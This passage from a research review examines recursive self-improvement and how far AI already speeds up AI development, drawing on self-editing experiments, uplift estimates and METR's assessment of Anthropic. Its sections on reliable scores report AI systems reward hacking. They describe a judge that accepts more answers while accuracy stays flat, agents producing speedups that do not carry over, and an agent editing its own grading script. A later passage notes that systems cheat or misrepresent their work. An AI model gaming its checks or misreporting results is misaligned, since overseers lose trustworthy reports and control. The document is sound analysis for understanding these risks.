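Few other studies have run a test as direct as this one. A later improver usually works on a better system, so its successes may come from that system and not from its own skill. To separate the two, researchers have to run the old and new improvers from the same starting point on the same budget. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, examined 114 studies of self-improvement and found 26 that claimed a better improver. Of those, 23 reported some relevant comparison, but only four compared the old and new improvers in this way.

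By that standard, the comparison run for the Darwin Gödel Machine is suggestive. It indicates that letting the editor change helped over the whole run, but it doesn't measure how much better any later editor was than the first. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that some newer systems, such as Hyperagents, also let the agent edit the procedure that generates the changes. The ability to edit that procedure doesn't guarantee that the agent will improve it.

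### Editing weights directly

In November 2026, Fan, He and colleagues showed in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* that a model can improve its own weights without further training. They gave an open Qwen model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, its graded answers to practice maths problems, and a programming session that blocked all training methods. The model wrote short programs that changed many of the weights according to a rule.

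The model's main fault was often failing to stop. On one problem, it repeated a single sentence 549 times and hit the length limit without answering. In each session, the model looked for the cause, tested edits on practice problems, and then submitted an edit or withdrew. The best edit adjusted one timing setting throughout a certain type of layer and raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Fewer answers hit the length limit, so the edit probably let the model use mathematical ability it already had.

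Fan and colleagues report that accuracy only rose over eight successive sessions, but every session started from the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one. The model withdrew in five sessions and submitted edits in the other three, with each new edit replacing the last. The edited model never became the editor, although Fan and colleagues suggest trying that next.

Model size made a large difference. The 2-billion-weight model in the same family made no edit, and the 9-billion-weight model submitted one that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The smaller models that did make edits added random noise to their weights and did not act on the test results in time. The largest model measured how its internal activity differed between finished and unfinished answers, and dropped edits that failed. This evidence comes from a handful of sessions with one family of models, but if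 the pattern continues, frontier models could be considerably better at editing their own weights.

Even the largest model was imprecise. In another experiment, Fan and colleagues overwrote a small part of a copy's weights with noise, which reduced its accuracy to zero, and asked the model to repair it. The model correctly identified the damaged section and restored accuracy to 33%, compared with 58.5% before the damage. But it also altered 19 healthy sections. Its change to the damaged section alone would have restored accuracy to 55%.

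### Why a reliable score is scarce

Language models can generate proposed changes with little computation, so the hard part is finding out which ones to keep. *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) measured how much computation this takes on 194 software tasks, counting tokens, the fragments of text that models process. In three methods that test their candidate changes, testing accounted for between 75% and 94% of the tokens used for improvement. A much simpler method that just kept a short note of lessons from past failures was at least as accurate as all three and used about two-thirds fewer tokens overall.

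The task sequences were short, which put methods that use many tokens on improvement at a disadvantage, because they had few tasks over which to save that many tokens. In one setting, a method called Meta-Harness used 578 million tokens on improvement and then about 30 million fewer than the note-keeping method to do 89 tasks. If it stopped updating and kept saving tokens at that rate, its savings would equal the tokens used on improvement after roughly 1,700 tasks. A company that runs an agent on millions of tasks could easily justify that use, unlike someone with a few hundred.

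Token counts also show how much computation testing takes. ELITE used about 80 million tokens per run, compared with 2.9 billion for the Darwin Gödel Machine. But it still needed some checks. When Ren and colleagues removed even the basic ones, the average final score fell to 59.4%, slightly below the agent's starting score.

Luck can also make scores misleading. Suppose 80 new agents are all exactly as good as the original, and each has a 50% chance of solving any one of 60 tasks. The best of them will typically score about 65%, so a loop that keeps the top scorer will record a 15-point improvement even though that agent is no better than the original. Testing it again on new tasks would reveal the mistake. The Darwin Gödel Machine's 30-point rise is too large to explain this way, particularly as its best agents were tested on 200 tasks, but luck could explain smaller gains in other work.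 Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that only 60% of the studies describing their own systems as recursive self-improvement evaluated them on tasks not used for selection, and only 22% checked the results of two or more repeat runs.

Repeatedly using the same test can also make a system good at that test and little else. In the DeepSeek experiments by Ren and colleagues, the Darwin Gödel Machine gained 26.7 points on the tasks used to guide its changes but got slightly worse on two other coding benchmarks. ELITE, which had no scores to adapt to, gained 9.3 and 5.3 points on those two benchmarks. The older systems did somewhat better with a second model. The original Darwin Gödel Machine agent's gains also carried over to another benchmark, perhaps because it started with many general weaknesses to fix. *RRSI* (2026) suggests limiting both the changes a system may propose and the ones it may keep,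 and reports better results on unfamiliar tasks. But RRSI was one of the three methods that the short note matched or beat.

The most worrying failure is reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe a study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while its true accuracy stayed the same. In a robotics study, changes to a robot's skills kept passing their tests, but the robot never completed the task the skills were meant for. If the judge misses the same errors as the system, further rounds of improvement can make those errors worse without any sign of it in the score.

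Hiding the deciding score from the system helps reduce reward hacking. AIDE² graded agents on data they could not see, and Srikanth and colleagues then checked for reward hacking on a new kind of task, writing code to make AI calculations run faster. In 55% of cases, the original agent produced speedups that looked good in isolation but did not carry over to real training. The final agent still did this in 32% of cases.

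The final agent had also patched a faulty script used to grade it, which failed every test case if any one of them crashed. Srikanth and colleagues present this as the agent repairing a fault it could have exploited, and that seems fair. But part of the rise in its grade may have come from the repair, and an agent that can fix its own grading script could also corrupt it.

### What the surveys conclude about unbounded improvement

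Chen and colleagues' survey distinguishes bounded self-refinement, in which a fixed outside standard defines improvement and the process converges, from open-ended self-improvement, in which the system can also change the standard. They find that bounded self-refinement is already normal practice in industry, while attempts at open-ended self-improvement have run into limits in every case that anyone has been able to measure.

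A system judged by a fixed test stops improving once good and better versions get the same score. A system that can rewrite its own test avoids that limit, but a higher score may no longer mean a better system. Someone could keep supplying harder tests, but the loop would then depend on whoever writes them.

Chen and colleagues also rank the available standards by reliability, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's evaluation of its own work at the bottom. Self-improvement has been strongest where the standard is most reliable, which helps to explain why so much of the evidence comes from code and mathematics. Research taste is harder to improve this way because some research decisions are slow or expensive to check, and no checker can determine which questions were worth asking.

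In the other large survey of 2026, also called *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but that nobody has yet established unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. The research roadmap *What Improves, Who Drives It* (November 2026) likewise finds no complete mechanism that turns progress on research tasks into lasting gains in the ability to do research.

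These conclusions come from published experiments, most of them small by a frontier developer's standards. An ELITE run with DeepSeek cost about $8, and the ignition test had three runs in each group. Experiments this small could easily miss a modest improvement in the improver, so the lack of proven acceleration is only weak evidence that a developer with a far larger budget would not find it.

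## AI doing the research that builds its successors

Frontier developers have the large budgets that the published self-improvement experiments lacked, and they use their current models mainly to help build the next ones. This does not require any system to rewrite itself. Most of the evidence comes from the companies, which choose what to publish and often use their own models to grade results.

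OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the company's use of coding agents into six phases of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing the results, and communicating them. Use grew in every phase between January and August 2026. The agents were used mainly for code at first, and high-level planning still made up a minimal share of what they wrote.

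### Writing code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic counted lines of production code, and the true share may be a little higher, because it could not trace all of Claude's lines and the lines not credited to Claude include files that no person wrote by hand. But a line count does not measure how hard the lines were to write, and engineers still directed and reviewed the work, so Claude could write 80% of the lines while doing much less than 80% of the engineering. The same caution applies to the eightfold rise since 2024 in the amount of code each engineer merges.

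The share of jobs Claude finishes unaided is more informative. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. A session counted as a success only if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction, but another copy of Claude made that judgment. In one such task, a routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days.

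Human review has become a bottleneck as the volume of code has grown. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. When Anthropic ran it on old code, it caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Many staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now roughly as good, though some disagree.

AI systems also help make the material that models learn from. Toner and colleagues report that developers use models on a massive scale to filter training data and grade answers. An employee of a frontier company told the workshop about using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for reinforcement learning, far more than one person could have built by hand.

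### Running experiments

Anthropic runs the same test on every model it releases. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. The average speedup rose from about threefold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52-fold with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

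The size of the speedup depends heavily on how much waste the starting code contains, so Anthropic warns against reading it as a gain in real training speed. Comparing the models with each other is more useful because they all did the same task. The human figure is only the time needed to reach a fourfold speedup, so it doesn't show how far a researcher would get with more time. The task also has a fast, reliable score, as do the tasks on which self-improving scaffolds do best.

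OpenAI's figures come from everyday research, where conditions are messier. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but the company's computing power had also grown. Agents are reportedly very good at fixing problems with research infrastructure. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for colleagues with stuck experiments, and one team stopped holding them. By mid-August, agents across the research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. That figure measures running time, and an agent's hour may be worth much more or much less than a researcher's.

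### Choosing experiments

In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which AI agents chose the experiments as well as running them. The project tested whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor does alone, and 100% meant it did as well as it does after training on correct answers. Two human researchers scored 23% in about a week. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared findings with one another and scored 97%.

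The agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing power. Two people working 40-hour weeks would have put in 80 hours, so the agents had roughly ten times as long. This difference matters less than it would between two human teams, because a company can run many agents at once. A bigger limitation is that the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. With a fixed scoring rubric and hundreds of hours of attempts, the agents may have found a method particularly suited to the test setting. People also chose the problem and wrote the rubric.

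Anthropic has also tested Claude's individual research decisions. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions in early 2026 when a researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared the answer with what the researcher had done. For Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, it rated the model's answer better than the researcher's choice in 51% of the comparisons. For Mythos Preview, the figure was 64%.

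These figures do not show that Claude chooses better than researchers do, because Anthropic picked moments when the human had gone wrong. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Taken at face value, the 64% and 20% rates imply that Claude would win most comparisons overall only if more than about two-thirds of researchers' decisions were poor. Hindsight also distorts both results, since the judge could see how the human's choice worked out but could only predict the outcome of Claude's. The rise from 51% to 64% on the same moments is better evidence, and it points to real improvement.

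### TasteVal

*TastyBench* (2025), an earlier attempt to measure research taste, separates strategic taste (picking a good problem) from tactical taste (designing and interpreting experiments).

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the tactical part by giving models and human experts the same problems. The models could not write or run experiment code. Instead, they described each experiment in words to a separate coding agent, which carried it out and reported back. The agent was always Claude Opus 4.8, for the human experts as well as the models, so nobody could gain an advantage by being a better programmer.

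The eight tasks included selecting pretraining data, fine-tuning models and defending them against hostile prompts. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing time on one H100 chip. The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and were paid to read up on the relevant field first. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the models were judged against the best attempt.

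The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the computing time an expert used to reach their final score divided by the time a model needs to match it. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, equivalent to matching a 40-hour expert result in a little over 17 hours. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus 5.5 was probably better than the experts, but by an uncertain amount. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the best models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

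Model performance measured by final scores after the full 40 hours, however, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no sign of acceleration. Both trends can be true because scores rise more slowly late in the 40 hours. Suppose an expert scores 0.95 after 20 hours and 1.00 after 40. A model that scores about 5% higher throughout would reach 1.00 after 20 hours, which gives it a multiplier of 2. A small advantage in the quality of the results can therefore save a lot of computing time.

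Jaffe and Sherburn also checked two concerns about the design. Dividing the work between two agents might have held models back, but Opus 4.8 did about equally well when it did both jobs. The other concern was that the tasks provided a clear score, which researchers at the frontier often lack. On four tasks, hiding the score and the scoring method cut the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop was not statistically significant, and the experts used for comparison had been able to see their scores. But a drop of the same size would put Opus 5.5 close to the expert level instead of well above it.

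### Judging results

The transcripts show that models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much scores varied between repeat runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point, so it could easily mistake luck for progress. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time.

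In another test, models predicted the score of an experiment before seeing the result. A researcher who can do this well saves computing time by skipping experiments with predictable outcomes. Models have closed about half the gap in accuracy between repeating the previous score and making the best prediction that random noise allows. On the current trend they would close 90% of the gap by October 2030, so this ability is improving much more slowly than the compute multiplier.

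A developer also has to know whether an agent reports its own work accurately. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they did, and that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. People at OpenAI still judge which ideas and results to pursue.

### Setting direction, and how much supervision remains

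People still set OpenAI's research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Anthropic reports large gaps in Claude's ability to choose goals, in both engineering and research. Staff give Claude goals and increasingly let it decide how to reach them.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure of how much AI research is done by AI. Chan and colleagues report that the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), gives the starting point as under 1% in February.

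The measure uses a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude assigned its level on the scale. The 26% is the share of work that AI led while a person supervised. AI at least collaborated in more than 90% of the work, but none of the work was fully autonomous.

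Part of the jump from 1% to 26% in five months may come from how the scale works. If many tasks were just below the line between "collaborates" and "leads", a modest improvement would have moved them across together. Anthropic's model was also grading its own contribution. Even so, grading alone is unlikely to explain a change this large, which is also consistent with the rising success rates on open-ended tasks.

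OpenAI says that, by its own measurements, it has met its goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The definition allows for this much help, so OpenAI has probably met the goal as worded, but a system that needs intervention this often is not independent.

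OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. The company says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. As Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called at the same time for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

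Google has published less detail. In a statement that Chan and colleagues quote, it reports using AI to different degrees in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas. The statement does not cover how much of that work AI could do alone.

### Whether the remaining human part is the part that matters

A sceptic can accept all these figures and still doubt that self-improvement will follow. Choosing a research problem takes few hours, but it determines whether the rest of the work is worth anything. If AI systems cannot choose problems, they remain capable assistants to human researchers, however much of the code they write.

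Some evidence supports this objection. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 model submissions and found no component that was absent from the existing literature. Ai2 (2026), a nonprofit research institute, gave agents a research idea and asked them to carry out the whole project, from writing the program to reporting the findings. The best agent often completed 60% to 70% of the steps but finished only 3% of the projects perfectly. Failures compound over a long project, as they would over the stages of an escape. However, the agents ran on models from spring 2026, and Chan and colleagues cite an automated system that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference.

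Anthropic replies that AI rarely advances through sudden insights. New ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design behind current frontier models, come years apart. In between, it says, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at that. TasteVal offers some support, because none of the experts' submissions contained an invented component either. About 72% combined existing methods and 20% followed a standard recipe. But 40 hours on one chip is little time to invent anything, so the result is better evidence about everyday research than about where major advances come from.

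If AI speeds up incremental work but not the search for major new ideas, developers will exhaust the incremental gains sooner and spend more of their time waiting for the next big idea. Incremental research also requires judgement. Anthropic's staff already have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue, which makes choosing among them more important.

Anthropic argues that progress will speed up even if Claude never acquires good research taste, because each researcher can steer much more work. This seems right. AI development at Anthropic was running around twice as fast in autumn 2026 as a year earlier, according to an independent analysis described in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). But if setting direction originally took 5% of the work and AI made the other 95% instantaneous, the whole process would be at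 most 20 times faster. That would be an enormous change, but people would still control its pace.

Anthropic also replies that taste may be one more ability that AI systems lack for a while and then acquire, as they did with explaining jokes. For tactical taste, the next-step test and TasteVal both support this. There is much less evidence about strategic taste. In *rTaste* (2026), agents proposed five small experiments, forecast the results and ranked the five before any of them ran. The agents did better than random at picking the experiment that the auditors valued most, but that is a low bar, and the auditors were also language models.

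Strategic taste is hard to measure partly because experts disagree about it. Anthropic built a benchmark from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, keeping cases where experienced researchers tended to agree. Even so, Anthropic estimates that human researchers would match the benchmark's answers only about 77% of the time. Training a model to choose problems well would be difficult for the same reason, and waiting to see which choices led to useful research could take months or years. So the claim that taste is improving holds for choosing experiments within a given problem, but is largely untested for choosing the problem.

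### Why experts reading the same facts disagree

Toner and colleagues describe a workshop held in July 2025, before most of these results, but their explanation of the disagreement still applies. Participants with strong views fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to very advanced systems, and the other expected slower progress that would level off with AI still behind people in some key areas. The two groups often talked past each other because they had different ideas of how automation proceeds.

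In one scenario, AI does a growing share of the research, and faster progress soon removes the remaining bottlenecks. If the human share of the work falls from 10% to 1% and then to 0.1%, the maximum speedup rises from 10x to 100x and then to 1,000x. In a less dramatic scenario, automation grows in the same way, but each round of research yields too little to sustain the next, so capabilities level off early.

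Another picture applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the parts of a process that haven't been sped up limit the speed of the whole. Here some tasks stay with people indefinitely, as in the example of the 20-fold ceiling. In the last picture, which the workshop called an expanding pie, progress may be very fast, but each advance creates a need for new kinds of human work that AI cannot yet do.

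A rise in AI-led work from 1% to 26% is consistent with all of these views. Someone who expects an explosion can point to the shrinking human share, while someone who expects a plateau can answer that AI has taken the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, so fast progress only means reaching the hard ones sooner. Failures can also be interpreted in different ways. At the time of the workshop, models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, which one side could read as a sign of limited general intelligence and the other as a problem with the software tools around the model.

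Some observations would still favour one side. If researchers kept moving to new kinds of work that AI could not do, that would support the expanding-pie view. If a company gave more of its computing power to experiments that AI had designed, that would suggest its leaders trusted AI's judgement about which experiments to run, since poor choices would cost the company money.

Toner and colleagues also rank research abilities in four levels: engineering, conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the top two. TasteVal now covers part of the third level, but strategy and leadership are much harder to test, because a realistic test might require running a whole research programme. Toner and colleagues warn that clear data about the upper levels may not appear until shortly before full automation.

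## How much AI is already speeding up AI progress

AI systems already do so much of the work at frontier companies that any effect on the pace of progress should be visible. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most thorough estimate, concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Other published figures range from a 20% slowdown to a twelvefold gain. Much of that range comes from treating three different quantities as one.

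Code output is the amount of code that people produce. Uplift is how many times more work a person gets done with AI than without it. The acceleration factor is the current speed of AI progress divided by its speed in a stated earlier period. Uplift is normally smaller than the rise in code output, because coding is only part of research. The acceleration factor is smaller still, because progress also depends on chips.

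### From faster coding to faster progress

Amdahl's law shows how much research speeds up when only the coding gets faster. If coding takes up a share *p* of the work and becomes *s* times faster, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

Suppose a research project takes 40 hours, half of them spent coding, and coding becomes eight times faster. The coding then takes 2.5 hours instead of 20, but the other 20 hours remain, so the project takes 22.5 hours and is about 1.8 times faster. If coding is 80% of the work, it falls from 32 hours to four, and the project takes 12 hours, which is about 3.3 times faster. Even if coding took no time at all, these speedups would rise only to 2 and 5.

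Ryan Greenblatt gives a rough formula for the next step, from faster research to faster progress, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. If researchers work *L* times faster and have *C* times as much computing power for experiments, software progress goes *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45 times faster. Software accounts for about two-thirds of AI progress, and larger training runs account for the rest. With an uplift of 4 and no extra computing power:

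4^0.55 ≈ 2.15

(2/3 × 2.15) + 1/3 ≈ 1.8

So a company whose researchers all worked four times faster would improve its models only about 1.8 times as fast. To double the pace, its researchers would need to work about 5.3 times faster. These figures depend heavily on the exponents, which are guesses. Redwood Research considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. Doubling the pace would require researchers to work about 21 times faster with an exponent of 0.3, or 3.7 times faster with 0.7.

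### What eight times as much code implies

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to estimate that gain, though some colleagues disagree with his analysis.

Writing eight times as much code is different from coding eight times faster. Amdahl's law assumes that each piece of research needs a fixed amount of code, so in the first example above, code output would rise only 1.8 times, the same as research output. However fast coding became, code output could at most double, because the other half of the work would take as long as before. An eightfold rise therefore means that researchers now write far more code for each piece of research.

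Kwa assumes they do so because the extra code is worth having. In the simplest economic model of this kind, uplift is the factor by which code output rose, raised to the power of coding's original share of working time. If output rose eightfold and coding originally took half of working time, uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

This estimate depends little on how well extra code can substitute for other research work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers must be coding about 23 times faster to produce eight times as much code, while spending only 17% of their time on it. They put the hours they save into other work, and uplift is 2.75. If code is a good substitute, they are coding only 4.8 times faster but spend 83% of their time on it, and uplift is 2.9. The differences in coding speed and time spent coding cancel almost exactly at an eightfold rise in code output, but would not at a much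 larger or smaller one.

The assumption that coding was half the job matters much more. With a share of 30%, the same formula gives an uplift of 1.9, and with 70% it gives 4.3. Kwa chose half because it was roughly the median answer among people he asked.

The extra code may also be worth less than the old code. When Kwa allows for AI speeding up routine code more than important code, the estimate drops to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI-assisted code can also be longer than it needs to be. In an early-2025 trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If AI makes Anthropic's code 1.8 times as long, near the middle of that range, uplift falls to about 2. Some code is also barely useful, such as code for a chart of a project's dependencies that nobody would have drawn by hand. However, the calculation leaves out AI's help with anything except code,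 which would raise the estimate. Kwa settles on about 2.5.

That figure seems reasonable for spring 2026, though it depends on researchers spending their time sensibly, and it is easy to write too much code when writing it takes almost no effort. In the Redwood Research formula, an uplift of 2.5 would make AI progress about 1.4 times as fast.

### Asking staff, and timing them

Anthropic has also asked its staff how much AI helps them, and their estimates have risen quickly. *wunan's Shortform* cites a late 2025 survey of heavy users with a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3. The median for Mythos Preview in March 2026 was 4. By autumn, staff were informally reporting about 12, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

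Answers like these are hard to interpret without the exact question, and Anthropic published almost no detail about the Mythos survey. Redwood Research points out that "four times as productive" could mean that AI is as useful as having everyone work four times faster, or as useful as having four times as many staff. The second is worth much less, because a large team has to coordinate and some work has to happen in order. It could also mean that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, although people would not have attempted many of those tasks by hand. Redwood Research guessed that AI was as useful as having everyone work about 1.55 times faster.

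An earlier survey, which Anthropic used in a February risk report, had similar problems. METR (2026) found that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing response as negative.

The best-known evidence against self-reports comes from a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on tasks that experienced open-source developers were doing anyway. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but their tasks took about 20% longer with it, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.44 (1.2 × 1.2). With the same proportional error, a reported uplift of 4 would really be about 2.8, though nobody knows whether the error has stayed the same size as the tools have improved.

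The slowdown has since ended. METR began a larger experiment with newer tools in August 2025, but explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that the results were unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Among those who took part, between 30% and 50% held back some tasks for the same reason. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and its estimate is probably a lower bound on the speedup. Developers' reluctance to work without AI suggests that they value it, but they could value it for making work more pleasant as well as faster.

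### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment avoids many of these problems because it starts with how fast the models are improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

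The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the method, which uses a statistical model to estimate each AI model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The models don't all have to be tested on the same benchmarks, so new ones can be added as the old ones become too easy. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To look for acceleration, analysts fit one straight line to the earlier scores and another to the later ones, then divide the second slope by the first.

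METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, Anthropic would have made nearly two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year. But the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied the way it analysed the data, and 1.1 would mean barely any acceleration. The confidence interval leaves out most of this uncertainty because it was calculated on the assumption that one way of doing the analysis is right.

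The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that the index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, making the later rise look too steep, or that other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Only the first explanation would make the true acceleration smaller than 1.9.

Overall, METR judged the acceleration to be about 2x on well-specified tasks, and it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3x or 3x. It based this judgement on much more than the index, but readers cannot see most of the other evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. This reason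 is believable, but the public has to rely on METR's judgement for the most important numbers.

METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

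Anthropic's private view was close to METR's. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of that document gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. Both organisations used Anthropic's data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, but it makes a simple mistake by METR less likely. The gap between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling.

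### Telling AI's contribution from other causes

Anthropic also hired people and bought chips during this period, but it had been doing both for years, so the historical rate already includes the effect of steady growth in staff and chips. They could explain the acceleration only if at least one of them started growing faster than before. An assessor can check this by comparing their growth rates in the two periods. METR did so for training compute and is confident that faster growth there did not cause the acceleration.

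It is harder to separate the effect of AI from that of a new training method or a run of good human ideas. Timing offers some evidence, since a speedup from AI should appear after researchers start using a stronger model internally. Comparing different parts of the work also helps, because progress should speed up most where AI does the most. Staff can estimate what they would have achieved without AI, though these estimates have the usual weaknesses of self-reports. METR had material for several of these checks, including separate data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, and Anthropic's own analyses of AI speedups.

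From this evidence, METR guessed that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) derives the same figure from METR's results. METR calls the 80% substantially uncertain, and its reasons for choosing that number are redacted.

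The blogger nostalgebraist, writing in late 2026 in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests that Anthropic's progress may have sped up in late 2025 because of reinforcement learning rather than coding agents, and that OpenAI got the same benefit about a year earlier. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the public index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that developers turned to reasoning models, which they train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. By nostalgebraist's analysis, that change came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's didn't start improving faster until late 2025. Each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once, and coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speedup.

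This objection is serious because it shows that the pace can double without any automation. It would also help explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included, since the earlier period would then already contain OpenAI's faster progress. The dates also fit, because Anthropic's scores began to climb faster in October 2025, yet by its own measure AI still led only about 1% of its research work in March 2026.

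METR partly agrees. It thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but claims that AI now sustains most of the faster pace. METR's chart shows roughly a straight line since October, though one might expect progress to have kept speeding up as AI took on more work. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, argues that faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster, so uplift has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Whether uplift can grow fast enough to raise the pace further depends on the returns to research effort.

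Cotra also works out how large the uplift must be if METR is right. Training compute is not growing faster than before, so all of the acceleration must come from software, which must be progressing at about two to three times its old speed. If labour and experimental computing power matter equally, the required uplift is the square of that, or between 4 and 9. Because several months at the faster pace would also have used up ideas, Cotra puts the required uplift at perhaps 10, meaning that every researcher would do ten days of work in one.

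That figure is close to the 12 that staff report, but self-reports are too unreliable for the match to be strong evidence. The figure is also four times Kwa's for the spring. Uplift may have risen that quickly, since AI led far more of the work by August, and Kwa counted only the help with code. But the gap could also mean that AI contributes less to the acceleration than METR believes. Under the Redwood Research formula, an uplift of only about 3.7 would make progress 1.7 times as fast, because the formula leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

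### Public models and internal ones

The public data on Anthropic's released models, taken alone, also fit a milder conclusion: scores jumped once, when Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, and the underlying rate of progress did not change. A one-off decision, such as training a much larger model, could have caused the jump. Progress would then have been fast for only a few months.

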